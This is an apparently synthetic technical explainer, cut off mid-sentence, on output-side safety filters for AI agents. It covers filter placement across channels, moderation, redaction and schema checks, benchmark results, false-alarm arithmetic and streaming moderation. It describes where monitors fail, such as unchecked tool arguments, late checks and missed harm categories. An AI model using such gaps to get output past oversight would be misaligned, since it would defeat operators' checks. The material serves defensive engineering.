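# Output-side safety filters: content moderation, personal-data redaction and checks after tool actions

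## What an output filter sees and when it acts

An output filter is software that checks an AI system's output before it reaches the recipient. The output may be a reply to a customer, an email the system is about to send or a note it is about to store. The filter can let the output pass, alter it or stop it. Output filters differ from input filters, which inspect what users and documents bring into the system, and from training, which changes how the model behaves. Common kinds are moderation classifiers, which label text as allowed or disallowed under a content policy; redaction, which masks or removes personal data; and schema validation, which tests whether an output has the right form.

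A simple chatbot's output is text on a screen, so there is one obvious place to filter it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools. Some of its text goes to a person and some goes to software that acts on it, so the position of a filter matters as much as its accuracy.

### How text becomes an answer or an action

A language model only produces text. The software around it, usually written by the company that deploys the model, uses labels in the output to determine what happens to each part of the text. OpenAI documents one such labeling scheme, the harmony format, for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message is labeled "final" for an answer to the user, "analysis" for the model's reasoning, or "commentary" for most tool calls. A tool call also names the tool as its recipient and gives the arguments, typically in JSON, a notation for named fields and their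 values. A marker at the end shows whether the model has finished its answer or requested a tool. The software displays the "final" text and passes the arguments to the named tool.

A tool call is a structured request by the model that other software carries out. The developer lists the available tools in advance, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. OpenAI's examples include tools for accessing account details and refunding lost orders. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model emits a request, the application (or, for some tools, the model provider's server) runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. This loop may repeat many times before the model writes the final answer, which is the text that the agent returns to the user at the end of a run.

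Some tool calls only fetch information, while others have side effects, meaning they change something outside the conversation. Anthropic's examples include sending an email, writing a file and updating a record. Disclosing data also counts as a side effect. A web search changes nothing on the search engine's side, but it gives the search terms to whoever runs the engine.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, defines four labels for these differences. A tool's developer can use them to declare whether the tool modifies its environment, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. If the developer declares nothing, the defaults are that the tool makes destructive changes, is unsafe to call again, and reaches outside parties. The declarations are only hints,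 since a dishonest developer can label a file-deleting tool as read-only.

### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent with three tools. `lookup_customer` takes an order number and returns the customer's record, which contains their name, home address, email address, telephone number and past orders. It doesn't change any data. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount and pays the money back, so repeating the call by mistake pays it twice. `send_email` takes a recipient, a subject and a body, and sends the message to someone outside the shop.

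1. A customer, Ms Okafor, writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken. She wants her money back and a confirmation by email. The shop's software joins her message to the agent's instructions and the three tool definitions and sends everything to the model. An input filter can run here, but there is no output yet.
2. The model produces some reasoning and then a call to `lookup_customer` with the order number. Channels: tool arguments, and displayed reasoning if the shop shows the reasoning on screen. Check point: the arguments, before the lookup runs.
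3. The software runs the lookup and receives the record. Check point: the tool result, before the model reads it. A filter could drop the home address here, because a refund does not require it.
4. The model calls `issue_refund` with order 4417 and £38. Channel: tool arguments. Check point: the arguments, before the money moves. The software then executes the call, and the shop has paid.
5. The payment company returns a confirmation. Check point: the tool result. A filter can change what the model reads about the payment, but the £38 has gone.
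6. The model calls `send_email` with Ms Okafor's address and a message. Channel: tool arguments. Check point: the arguments, before the software sends the email. Afterwards a copy sits in a mailbox that the shop does not control.
7. The model writes a short summary of the case, and the software saves it in case she writes again. Channel: memory. Check point: the summary, before the software stores it.
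8. The model writes the final answer, which tells Ms Okafor that her refund is on its way. Channel: final answer. Check point: the text, before she receives it.

The software also logs prompts, tool calls and results throughout the run, and a filter can run before each entry is written. A shop that filters only the final answer runs its only check at step 8, after the refund and the email.

A channel is any path by which content leaves the model. The shop's agent uses five channels, and a sixth is added when several agents share the work.

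| Channel | What it carries in the example | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The reply about the refund | The customer |
| Tool arguments | Order number, amount, email address and body | The tool, and anyone the tool passes them to |
| Messages to other agents | A case handed to a separate fraud-checking agent, if the shop has one | The other agent and its operator |
| Memory | The saved summary | Later runs, possibly with other users |
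| Logs | Copies of every step | Engineers and monitoring companies |
| Displayed reasoning | The model's working before each call | The customer, if the shop shows it |

Other lists divide the channels slightly differently. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, lists seven: final outputs, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs, and lasting artifacts such as generated files. The table omits tool results because they carry content towards the model, but they are worth checking because the model may repeat what it has read. A generated file usually leaves through the arguments of the tool that writes it. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) uses a broader test, under which anything an outsider can observe may leak if it depends on the system's private data.

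Commercial products differ in how many of these points they cover. Microsoft's Foundry service for building agents supports four: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. The two tool checks are still in preview. Microsoft's newer Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules on agents, has eight. It adds checks when the agent starts and shuts down, and it checks the model's input and output separately. The check after the model's response can stop a bad tool call before the software acts on it. Frameworks run their checks in different orders, which affects how much protection they give.

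### Three checks and four responses

Moderation, redaction and schema validation each check the same text for something different. Suppose the agent drafts an email that calls Ms Okafor an idiot, confirms the refund and includes her home address.

Moderation checks whether the policy allows the content. A moderation classifier typically scores the text in several categories, such as hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. A classifier that covers insults should flag the draft, but a home address doesn't affect the score because it isn't an insult.

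A redaction filter checks whether the text contains personal data that the recipient should not get. Personal data, or personally identifiable information (PII), is data that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other data. The filter described in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, part of the manual for Amazon's cloud service, can replace a name with {NAME} and an email address with {EMAIL} without changing the surrounding text. Such a filter would mask the address in the draft but leave the insult in place.

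Schema validation checks whether the output has the required fields, with the right types and permitted values. The draft passes because it has a recipient, a subject and a body, all of them text. The check is more useful on `issue_refund`, where a schema can reject a missing order number, an amount written in words or a refund above £200. Such a schema cannot verify that 4417 is the order Ms Okafor complained about.

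When a check fails, the software can respond in four main ways. It can block the output, mask the offending part and let the rest through, retry by returning the output to the model with an instruction to correct it, or escalate to a person. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for a set of general-purpose Python checks, includes all four under slightly different names. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes a detect mode, in which the filter only reports what it found, so that a developer can study its mistakes before they affect customers.

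Masking suits personal data in a reply and retrying suits a malformed field, but whether either works also depends on where the output is going. If a filter masks the recipient's address in a call to `send_email`, the email can't be delivered. In Pydantic's system, a check can hold a tool call for human approval only before the tool runs. A check can still request a retry afterwards, but this runs the tool a second time, so Ms Okafor may be refunded £76 for a £38 kettle. Blocking a result after the tool has run hides it from the model but doesn't undo the tool's action.

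OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* places human approval just before a side effect, such as a cancellation or an edit. The run pauses, a person approves or rejects the tool call, and the same run resumes.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can miss a reply it should catch or catch one it should let through, and the standard measures all come from four counts. As an invented example, suppose the shop collects 1,000 of its agent's draft replies, has people mark the 50 that should be caught, and then runs a filter over all 1,000.

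| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Should be caught | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unacceptable items that the filter catches (40 of 50, or 80%). The miss rate is one minus recall (20%). The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the filter flags (19 of 950, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are unacceptable (40 of 59, or about 68%).

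Precision depends heavily on how common bad output is. If only 5 drafts in 1,000 deserved a flag, the same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 20 good ones. Precision would fall to about 17%, or five false alarms for every real problem caught. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. Google's teaching material on classifiers gives the example of a model that never flags anything, which is 99% accurate when 1% of items are bad.

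These figures also need a unit. If a redaction filter masks nine of the ten pieces of personal data in an email, its recall is 90% counted by piece, but the email still discloses the tenth.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the filter flags content that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase misses, so a single recall figure describes a filter at only one setting. The same label for a setting can have opposite meanings in different products. In Microsoft's Foundry, a severity threshold of "High" flags only the most severe content, whereas in AWS's filters, a strength of "High" blocks content even when the classifier has low confidence that anything is wrong.

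### Misjudged content and gaps in coverage

A filter misjudges content when it receives the content but gives it the wrong label. The content may be ambiguous. AWS points out that a string of digits can be a user's ID or an encryption key, depending on the words around it. Often the filter lacks the facts it needs. Microsoft notes that classifiers often receive only an isolated piece of text, without the name of the tool about to run or the data that the agent has already read. For example, a moderation classifier will treat "Your refund has gone through" as harmless even when the agent addresses it to the wrong customer. Better classifiers, more context and a different threshold can all reduce these errors. Recall and the false-positive rate measure them, provided that the test items resemble real traffic.

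A filter can also fail through a gap in coverage, when content or an effect never reaches it or reaches it too late. AWS states that its personal-data filter does not evaluate tool arguments or tool results, so a customer's email address passes unmasked to a tool that writes a file. The original request also stays unmasked in the input field of the service's logs. AWS's filters do not cover reasoning blocks in model responses. In OpenAI's toolkit for agents, output checks run only on the agent that produces the final output, so any other agents in the chain need their own checks. An application has even less opportunity to intervene when a tool runs on the model provider's servers, because it usually learns of the call only after the call is complete.

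A filter that acts too late has the same result as no filter. If it inspects a reply after the first half has appeared on the customer's screen, it cannot withdraw that half, and a filter on the final answer cannot stop an email sent two steps earlier. However, some effects, such as a refund, may be partly reversible.

Changing a filter's threshold cannot close a gap in coverage, and the usual measures do not reveal one. Recall, for example, counts only the items that the filter checks. The shop could install a redaction filter with perfect recall on final answers, and it would mask Ms Okafor's home address in the reply at step 8. But the same address would already have gone out at step 6, in the body of an email to a stranger.

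## Choosing and tuning a moderation classifier for responses

Suppose the shop runs every draft reply and email through a moderation classifier before sending it. The shop still has to choose a classifier and decide how readily it should flag content. Most products are one of three types: classifiers with categories fixed in training, models that apply a written policy at run time, and general-purpose language models that a developer instructs to act as a judge.

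### How the main types work

To build a classifier, developers gather example texts, label each one under a content policy, and adjust a model until its output matches the labels. The classifier then applies the policy only as it has learned it from those examples. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 openly available models in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, and the form of the output varies among them. DuoGuard produces a separate probability for each of 12 categories, and a text counts as unsafe if any exceeds 0.5. Llama Guard 4, from Meta, returns "safe" or "unsafe" with codes for the type of violation. Qwen Guard, from Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context.

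Trained classifiers are usually small, so they add little delay and a developer can run them on every response. However, they are hard to adapt to new rules. If the shop decides that its agent must never promise a delivery date, a classifier trained on violence and hate has no category for that, and adding one takes new labelled examples and another round of training.

A policy-reading model receives the policy together with the text. OpenAI released two of these in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The developer writes the rules in ordinary language, and the model reasons about them before producing a label. The shop could add its rule about delivery dates in one sentence and start using it the same afternoon. A person can also check the reasoning when a decision looks odd, but it can contain invented content, including language that does not match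 the supplied policy, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth training for a complex risk. It also says the model can be slow and compute-intensive, which makes it hard to run on all of a platform's content. For Safety Reasoner, its internal counterpart, OpenAI uses smaller and faster classifiers to select the content that needs assessment. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users do not have to wait. OpenAI can then intervene later, but the user may already have the text.

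OpenAI also tested how well its models apply several policies to one text at the same time. It counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model. This scoring is severe, because a model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right in only 47% of cases. On two public moderation datasets, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 82.9% and 79.3%. A shop that wants to know whether its delivery-date rule works should measure that rule by itself.

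A general-purpose model can also serve as the classifier if the developer sends it the text and asks whether it is harmful. This needs no training data or policy document, but the wording of the question matters. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested four general models with a short question, a longer policy-style instruction, and the longer instruction plus a list of harm categories. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% with the short question to 86.1% with the policy-style instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. The comparison used prompts rather than responses, but it gives little reason to expect one wording to suit every model. A model may also fail to return a usable verdict, as the open model gpt-oss-20b did for about 90 of 1,300 responses, so the shop's software needs a rule for that case.

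### Results on clear-cut responses

BELLS-O is a benchmark for moderation filters and related safeguards. None of its authors works for a company that sells them. The abstract, which Waibl and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers 28 systems from 17 providers. In content moderation, the best specialised systems caught about 95% of harmful items and the best general models about 94%, with false-positive rates of 2% or less. The specialised systems ran 5 to 10 times faster and cost about a tenth as much.

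A revised version of the paper expands the list to 33 systems and weakens the claims about speed and cost. Waibl and colleagues now report that the specialised systems are about five times faster, comparing the medians of the two groups. Among systems that developers reach over the internet, they are about three times faster. Waibl and colleagues also now find that cost depends more on how the developer runs the model than on its type. The table gives some of their results for responses, with each system processing one response at a time.

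| Filter | Type | Recall | False-positive rate | Seconds per response | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | Trained | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Trained | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Trained | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 | $0.10 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Trained | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 | Free |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Trained | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 | $0.03 |
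| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Policy-reading | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.11 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |

A filter's type predicts its speed better than its accuracy. Trained classifiers range from 18% to almost 96% recall, so recommending one without naming a specific model is poor advice. Ministral 3B has the highest recall, but it flags about one acceptable response in 14. Running Qwen3Guard on many responses at once cuts its cost from about 9 cents to 1 cent per 1,000 responses, but batching suits a nightly review better than a live chat.

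These figures come from fairly easy material. The response test has 1,000 harmful and 300 acceptable prompt-response pairs. Waibl and colleagues started from clearly harmful or clearly benign prompts and left out borderline cases. A language model without the usual safety training wrote the responses, and another model paraphrased them. One author then reviewed 200 of the harmful pairs and all the acceptable ones by hand. The benchmark contains no real traffic or agents. Recall on a shop's own drafts could well be lower, since rude or misleading replies to ordinary customers are rarely so blatant.

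The paraphrasing addresses a problem that may arise in any test on machine-written text, where a filter scores higher because a related model wrote the text. In an early run, a filter based on a Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the others, on prompts that included many written by another Mistral model. After a different model rewrote those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while no other filter's result changed much. The filter had apparently been responding to the other Mistral model's style. If the shop generates test replies with one company's model, it should be cautious about a high score for that company's filter.

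### Much lower scores on another benchmark

In a paper at an ICLR 2026 workshop, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali reported that the best model they tested, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard, caught 84.0% of the unsafe items. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 24.9%. A developer who read only this paper would rule out those last two filters, which scored 82.3% and 90.2% on responses in BELLS-O.

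Harsh and colleagues tested prompts, not responses, which accounts for part of the gap. Llama Guard 4 also did worse on prompts in BELLS-O, with a recall of 70.4%. The difference is even larger for some general models. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 64.6% of the harmful prompts and 92.1% of the harmful responses. The purpose of a request can be unclear, whereas an answer usually contains the harmful detail. Results on prompts are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will filter responses.

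Most of the remaining gap for Llama Guard 4 seems to come from one data source, RealToxicityPrompts. Harsh and colleagues combined four datasets totaling 79,331 items, and RealToxicityPrompts supplied 73% of the unsafe items and all of the safe ones. Llama Guard 4's recall was 22% on that source, 63% on BeaverTails, 92% on HarmBench and 93% on StrongREJECT. Its recall on the last three combined is about 64%, fairly close to its 70.4% on the BELLS-O prompts. The same calculation for Qwen Guard gives about 94%, and a larger version of that model scored 94.9% in BELLS-O.

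People labelled the BeaverTails items, but an automatic toxicity scorer, the Perspective API, rated the texts in RealToxicityPrompts. Harsh and colleagues counted every text with a score above 0.5 as unsafe, so recall on this source measures how often a filter agrees with another classifier. When they raised the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, Llama Guard 4's recall over the whole collection rose from 25% to 50%, although the filter had not changed. Their score also averages the toxicity of a prompt and of the text that follows it. If the filters received only the prompt, some of their apparent misses may be due to toxic text they never received.

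gpt-oss-safeguard does not fit this explanation. Without RealToxicityPrompts its recall is still only about 37%, compared with 89.0% on the BELLS-O prompts. Harsh and colleagues gave the model a separate policy for each harm category, and a policy-reading model's score depends on the quality of the policy as well as on the model. That may explain the difference, but neither paper tests it.

Experts and well-made moderation systems disagree about what counts as harmful. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran 1.3 million generated sentences, some of which used a slur in a positive statement about a group, through several moderation systems. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful regardless of context, while other systems gave more weight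 to the overall sentiment. Either treatment can be correct under some policy, so a filter's measured recall depends partly on whose policy the labels follow.

Which benchmark is more useful depends on what the shop wants to stop. Its most likely problem is an agent that insults a customer. BELLS-O has no category for insults, and its response test leaves out hate speech because the model's responses in that category rarely added new harmful information. The test by Harsh and colleagues includes harassment, and Qwen Guard caught 78% of those items while Llama Guard 4 caught 19%. Although its labels are noisy and its scores are lower, this test may be more relevant to the shop.

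A better approach is to test candidates on the shop's own responses. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, publishes software for this called *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*. It puts about 30 filters behind a common interface, runs them over a dataset the developer chooses, and records each verdict and how long it took. The licence covers only noncommercial use, so the shop would need a separate agreement. CeSIA's public leaderboard weights detection, false positives, speed and cost equally by default. Few deployments would weigh them that way, but users can change the weights.

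### False alarms when harmful responses are rare

About three quarters of the responses in BELLS-O are harmful, but for a deployed assistant the share may be 0.1% or less. Suppose a filter checks one million responses, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. With 95% recall, it catches 950 of these and misses 50. With a 2% false-positive rate, it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 acceptable responses. Only 950 of the 20,930 flags are correct, a precision of 4.5%.

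| False-positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 999 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, roughly half of the flags are correct. The general formula, with *p* for the share of responses that are harmful, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

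When harm is rare and recall is high, precision is about 50% if the false-positive rate equals the share of responses that are harmful. If one response in 10,000 were harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% to reach that precision. A developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common harmful responses are before deciding whether a false-positive rate of 2%, or even 0.1%, is acceptable.

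Ranking filters by recall alone rewards them for flagging more of everything. Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should come first because a missed harm poses more risk than a false alarm. That may be true of a single item, but the numbers of missed harms and false alarms can differ enormously. The recall and precision they report for Qwen Guard imply that it flagged about 46% of the safe items in their test. At that rate, it would wrongly flag some 460,000 of the million responses, though the noisy labels probably exaggerate this figure.

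Operators can move Qwen Guard's threshold by choosing whether to treat its "controversial" label as safe or unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues counted controversial items as unsafe (the strict setting), recall was 84.0% and precision was 68.8%. Counting them as safe (the loose setting) lowered recall to 46.8% and raised precision to 89.1%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7%. The choice has a smaller effect on the 8-billion-parameter version's recall on the responses in BELLS-O, which is 95.8% in the strict setting and 88.8% in the loose one. At those rates, the loose setting would miss 70 more of every 1,000 harmful responses. The shop would have to measure on its own traffic how many false alarms the loose setting would avoid.

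The right setting also depends on what happens after a flag. If the software blocks flagged replies, the 2% filter denies 19,980 customers an ordinary answer. If people review every flag for 30 seconds, the 2% filter creates about 174 hours of work per million responses, against 16 hours for the 0.1% filter. A low threshold makes more sense when a flag only triggers another automatic check. The shop may also want a lower threshold for encouragement of self-harm than for mild rudeness, because missing it could do much more harm. A classifier with a separate score for each category makes this possible, although the false alarms from all the categories add up.

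Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *GUARDSET-X* that many hosted filters return a verdict without a confidence score, which leaves developers little to adjust. With a classifier built on a language model, a developer can use the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score. Kang, Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that this score works as a true probability of harm, but it can still rank responses, which is enough for setting a threshold. The shop could score a large sample of acceptable replies, set the threshold so that only the tolerated share of them exceeds it, and then measure recall at that threshold on a separate set of harmful replies.

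The sample has to be large, because a score of 0.0% on a small benchmark doesn't show that a filter is ready for heavy traffic. Several filters in BELLS-O flagged none of the 300 acceptable responses, but the 95% interval for their false-alarm rate runs from zero to 1.3%. At 1.3%, the million responses would produce nearly 13,000 false alarms and a precision of about 7%. To bring the top of the interval down to 0.1% with the same method, the shop would need about 3,800 acceptable responses and still no false alarms.

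Much lower false-positive rates are possible when a filter targets one well-defined danger, which is easier than also having to recognise insults, scams and self-harm. Anthropic runs filters called Constitutional Classifiers around its own models, mainly to keep them from giving information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The United Nations University summary *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’* gives false-positive rates on live traffic of 0.38% for the earlier generation and 0.05% for a later one. On the million responses, those rates would produce about 3,800 and 500 false alarms. If recall were 95% in both cases, precision would rise from 20% to 66%.

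### Harm that classifiers overlook

A filter with high overall recall can still miss many harmful responses in a particular category. Across their prompt and response tests, Waibl and colleagues found 30 cases in which a filter's recall in one category was at least 20 percentage points below its own average. Llama Guard 4 catches 82.3% of harmful responses overall, but only 43% of those about cheating, plagiarism, credential fraud and spam. GPT-5-nano catches 90.3% overall, but only 67% of sexual content. Each category has only about 100 items, so the category figures could be off by about nine points in either direction.

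Some harm is implicit, meaning that the words are ordinary but the message is harmful. For example, "I know which school your daughter goes to" can be a threat. Harsh and colleagues tested 14 models, which on average caught only 43% of threats, compared with 78% of content about suicide and self-harm. In their tests, Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of harm in explicit categories and 83% in implicit ones, and they suggest that it relies on keywords.

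This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 83% appears to be the average for threats, harassment and profanity. Profanity is explicit, but a model trained to recognise hazards may not classify it as one. The two groups of categories also come largely from different datasets with different kinds of labels. BELLS-O offers better evidence on responses. On average, the filters it tested caught 95% of responses about physical harm, but 78% of those in a category that covers scams, manipulation and misinformation. OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 93% and 32%. Scams may be harder to catch because a fraudulent email can consist entirely of polite sentences about an invoice.

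Other harm falls outside the categories that a classifier learned. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 official policies, from company conduct rules to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They generated texts that break these rules, along with acceptable texts on the same topics, and tested 19 filters on statements, requests and conversations. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the violations in cybersecurity but 3.4% of those under the GDPR. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 13% on messaging platforms and none in finance. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 86% in finance, so a classifier can detect violations there. Some of the researchers work for Virtue AI, which sells safety filters and so has an interest in showing that existing ones fall short. Its own products were not among the 19 tested.

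A newer version of a classifier can also do worse on some kinds of content. In the same test, Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of the GDPR violations, while Llama Guard 4 caught only 3.4%. On messaging platforms the newer version did better, with 55% against 36%. Teams should therefore rerun their own tests on a new release before relying on it.

Language is another likely weak point, but the evidence is thin. Harsh and colleagues tested only English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with a multiple-choice knowledge quiz that it says does not directly assess classification. At the highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. A model that understands a language less well will probably also make more moderation errors in it, though the gap could be quite different from the one on the quiz. If the shop answers customers in two languages,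 it needs test replies in each and a separate recall figure for each, because a combined figure would mostly reflect the language with more replies.

Moderation classifiers are also not designed to detect false statements. Suppose the agent tells a customer that a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use. The reply is polite and contains no forbidden topic, but a customer who trusts it could be burned. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether the claims in their harmful responses were true, and they explain that moderation filters classify intent and type of content rather than check facts. A policy that forbids false statements would not by itself enable a policy-reading model to detect them. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b short factual questions without access to the web, the model answered 14% correctly and 82% incorrectly. To catch the claim about the kettle, the shop would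 have to compare the reply with the product's safety information.

### Judging the response together with the prompt

Some responses are harmful only because of the message they answer. If a customer writes that he feels like throwing the kettle at his neighbour and the agent replies "Good idea, go ahead", the reply encourages violence. The same reply would be harmless if the customer had said he wanted to order a second kettle. A classifier that receives only the reply gives it the same score in both cases, so no threshold can separate them.

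Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers system used one classifier for prompts and another for responses, and each judged only its own side of the conversation. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* attributes part of the system's weakness to this separation. A response that looks benign by itself is easier to identify as harmful beside the prompt that produced it. Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier, which assesses the response in the context of the prompt.

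*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people deliberately tried to get past the filters, the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many serious failures per attempt as separate classifiers did. It needed more computing power because it processes the conversation as well as the answer. To reduce the computing power needed, the system screens all traffic with lightweight classifiers and sends only suspicious exchanges to more computationally demanding ones. The exchange classifier also works while the model is still writing, which raises separate problems about partial responses.

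Anthropic does not offer these classifiers as a standalone product, but the shop can apply the same principle by sending the prompt and the response together to any classifier that accepts both. The latest message may not provide enough context, because a response of "Go ahead" could answer something the customer wrote three messages earlier, and whether an email is appropriate may depend on the original complaint.

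Giving the classifier more context also creates a new source of error. If a customer asks for something harmful and the agent refuses, the exchange contains a harmful prompt and an acceptable response. Some guard models label each separately, and Waibl and colleagues used only the response label when they scored output filters. A shop that mistakenly acts on the prompt label will block its agent's refusals of harmful requests.

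## Moderating a response while it is being displayed

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most chat products stream the response, displaying each token as it arrives, so that the customer doesn't have to wait for the full text. This is a problem for a filter that needs the complete text, because the customer sees part of the response before the filter can check it. The shop can hold text back until the filter has checked it, or display it immediately and withdraw it if the check fails.

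Withdrawing text only removes it from the screen. The customer may already have read it, copied it or taken a screenshot. If the reply contained another customer's telephone number, Ms Okafor can still ring it. Holding text avoids this, but it makes every customer wait, including the great majority whose replies are fine.

### How much text appears before a check finishes

Suppose the agent writes 50 tokens a second, the filter runs after every block of 100 tokens, and each check takes half a second. If a bad passage starts at the beginning of a block, the agent finishes the block and writes another 25 tokens while the filter runs. By the time the filter stops the response, the customer has seen 125 tokens of the passage, or roughly 90 words.

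If the shop holds each block instead, the first token waits two seconds for the rest of the block and half a second for the check, about 2.5 seconds in all. For a block of *n* tokens, a writing speed of *r* tokens a second and a check that takes *c* seconds:

bad tokens displayed = *n* + *rc*

delay of a held block's first token = *n*/*r* + *c*

| Tokens per block | Bad tokens displayed, at most | Delay of first token if held | Checks in a 600-token response |
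|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 50 | 1.0 s | 24 |
| 100 | 125 | 2.5 s | 6 |
| 200 | 225 | 4.5 s | 3 |

The second column assumes that the filter recognises the passage at the first opportunity. If the filter also needs the next block to recognise it, another full block is displayed.

Holding each block until it has been checked delays the end of a response less than the beginning. If the model keeps writing during each check, the last token appears only half a second late, although the text arrives in bursts. With blocks of fewer than 25 tokens, the model would finish each block before the filter had checked the previous one, so the shop would have to run several checks at once.

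Many of the shop's replies are short enough to hold until they have been checked. An 80-token reply takes 1.6 seconds to write, and holding it for a single check brings the total wait to 2.1 seconds. The shop also gains nothing by streaming the text of an email, since Ms Okafor can't read it until the software sends it. Streaming matters more for long answers, such as step-by-step instructions for descaling a kettle.

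### Filters for unfinished text

Smaller blocks reduce the exposure and the delay, but they give the filter less context. NVIDIA, whose NeMo Guardrails software checks streamed text in blocks, says that blocks of 200 to 256 tokens provide better context for some checks, while blocks of 128 tokens reduce the delay.

A classifier trained on complete responses can do badly on partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained such a classifier and then ran it on similar responses as they grew. The 7-billion-parameter version caught 98% of the harmful responses but also stopped 37% of the benign ones, compared with about 7% wrongly flagged when it judged complete responses.

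Repeated checking also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of fragments and checks a response 16 times, it will stop 7.7% of acceptable responses, assuming independent errors. Successive checks cover much of the same text, so their errors will tend to coincide and the real figure should be lower. Still, a developer comparing streaming filters needs to know what share of acceptable responses each one stops at any point, because the false-alarm rate per check can be much lower.

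Li and colleagues designed the Streaming Content Monitor from the start to work on partial responses. They collected 29,000 prompt-response pairs and used a language model to label each sentence as harmful or benign. A program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. This rule is crude because "kitchen" counts as harmful if it appears in a sentence about making poison there. They trained the monitor on these labels and on a label for the whole response, and penalized it when its judgments of the tokens and of the whole response disagreed, for example when it judged a response harmful but none of the tokens in it harmful.

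The monitor scores each token as it arrives and stops the response once it has counted *k* harmful tokens. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. A children's service might therefore choose a small *k*, while the shop might choose a larger one and accept a few more misses to avoid cutting off ordinary replies.

The three sizes of monitor achieved F1 scores between 95.6% and 97.9%, averaged over harmful and benign responses. Classifiers of the same sizes that judged complete responses scored between 92.8% and 98.2%, so judging partial responses reduced accuracy little or not at all. The largest monitor wrongly stopped about 2% of benign responses. However, the test responses came from the same collection as the training data, so results on a shop's traffic could be worse.

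On average, the monitor stopped a harmful response after 18% of its tokens. Harmful responses in the collection average about 415 words, so users would still see about 75 words. The monitor adds no wait, but it can't ensure that the opening is safe, and with a larger *k* it lets several harmful words through by design before stopping the response.

StreamGuard is designed to act before harmful words appear. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained it to estimate how harmful an unfinished response is likely to become. For each fragment in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and an existing safety classifier scored all 16. The average became the fragment's target score. "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high score if most continuations include them. StreamGuard learns to predict this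 average, so it doesn't have to write any continuations while a customer waits.

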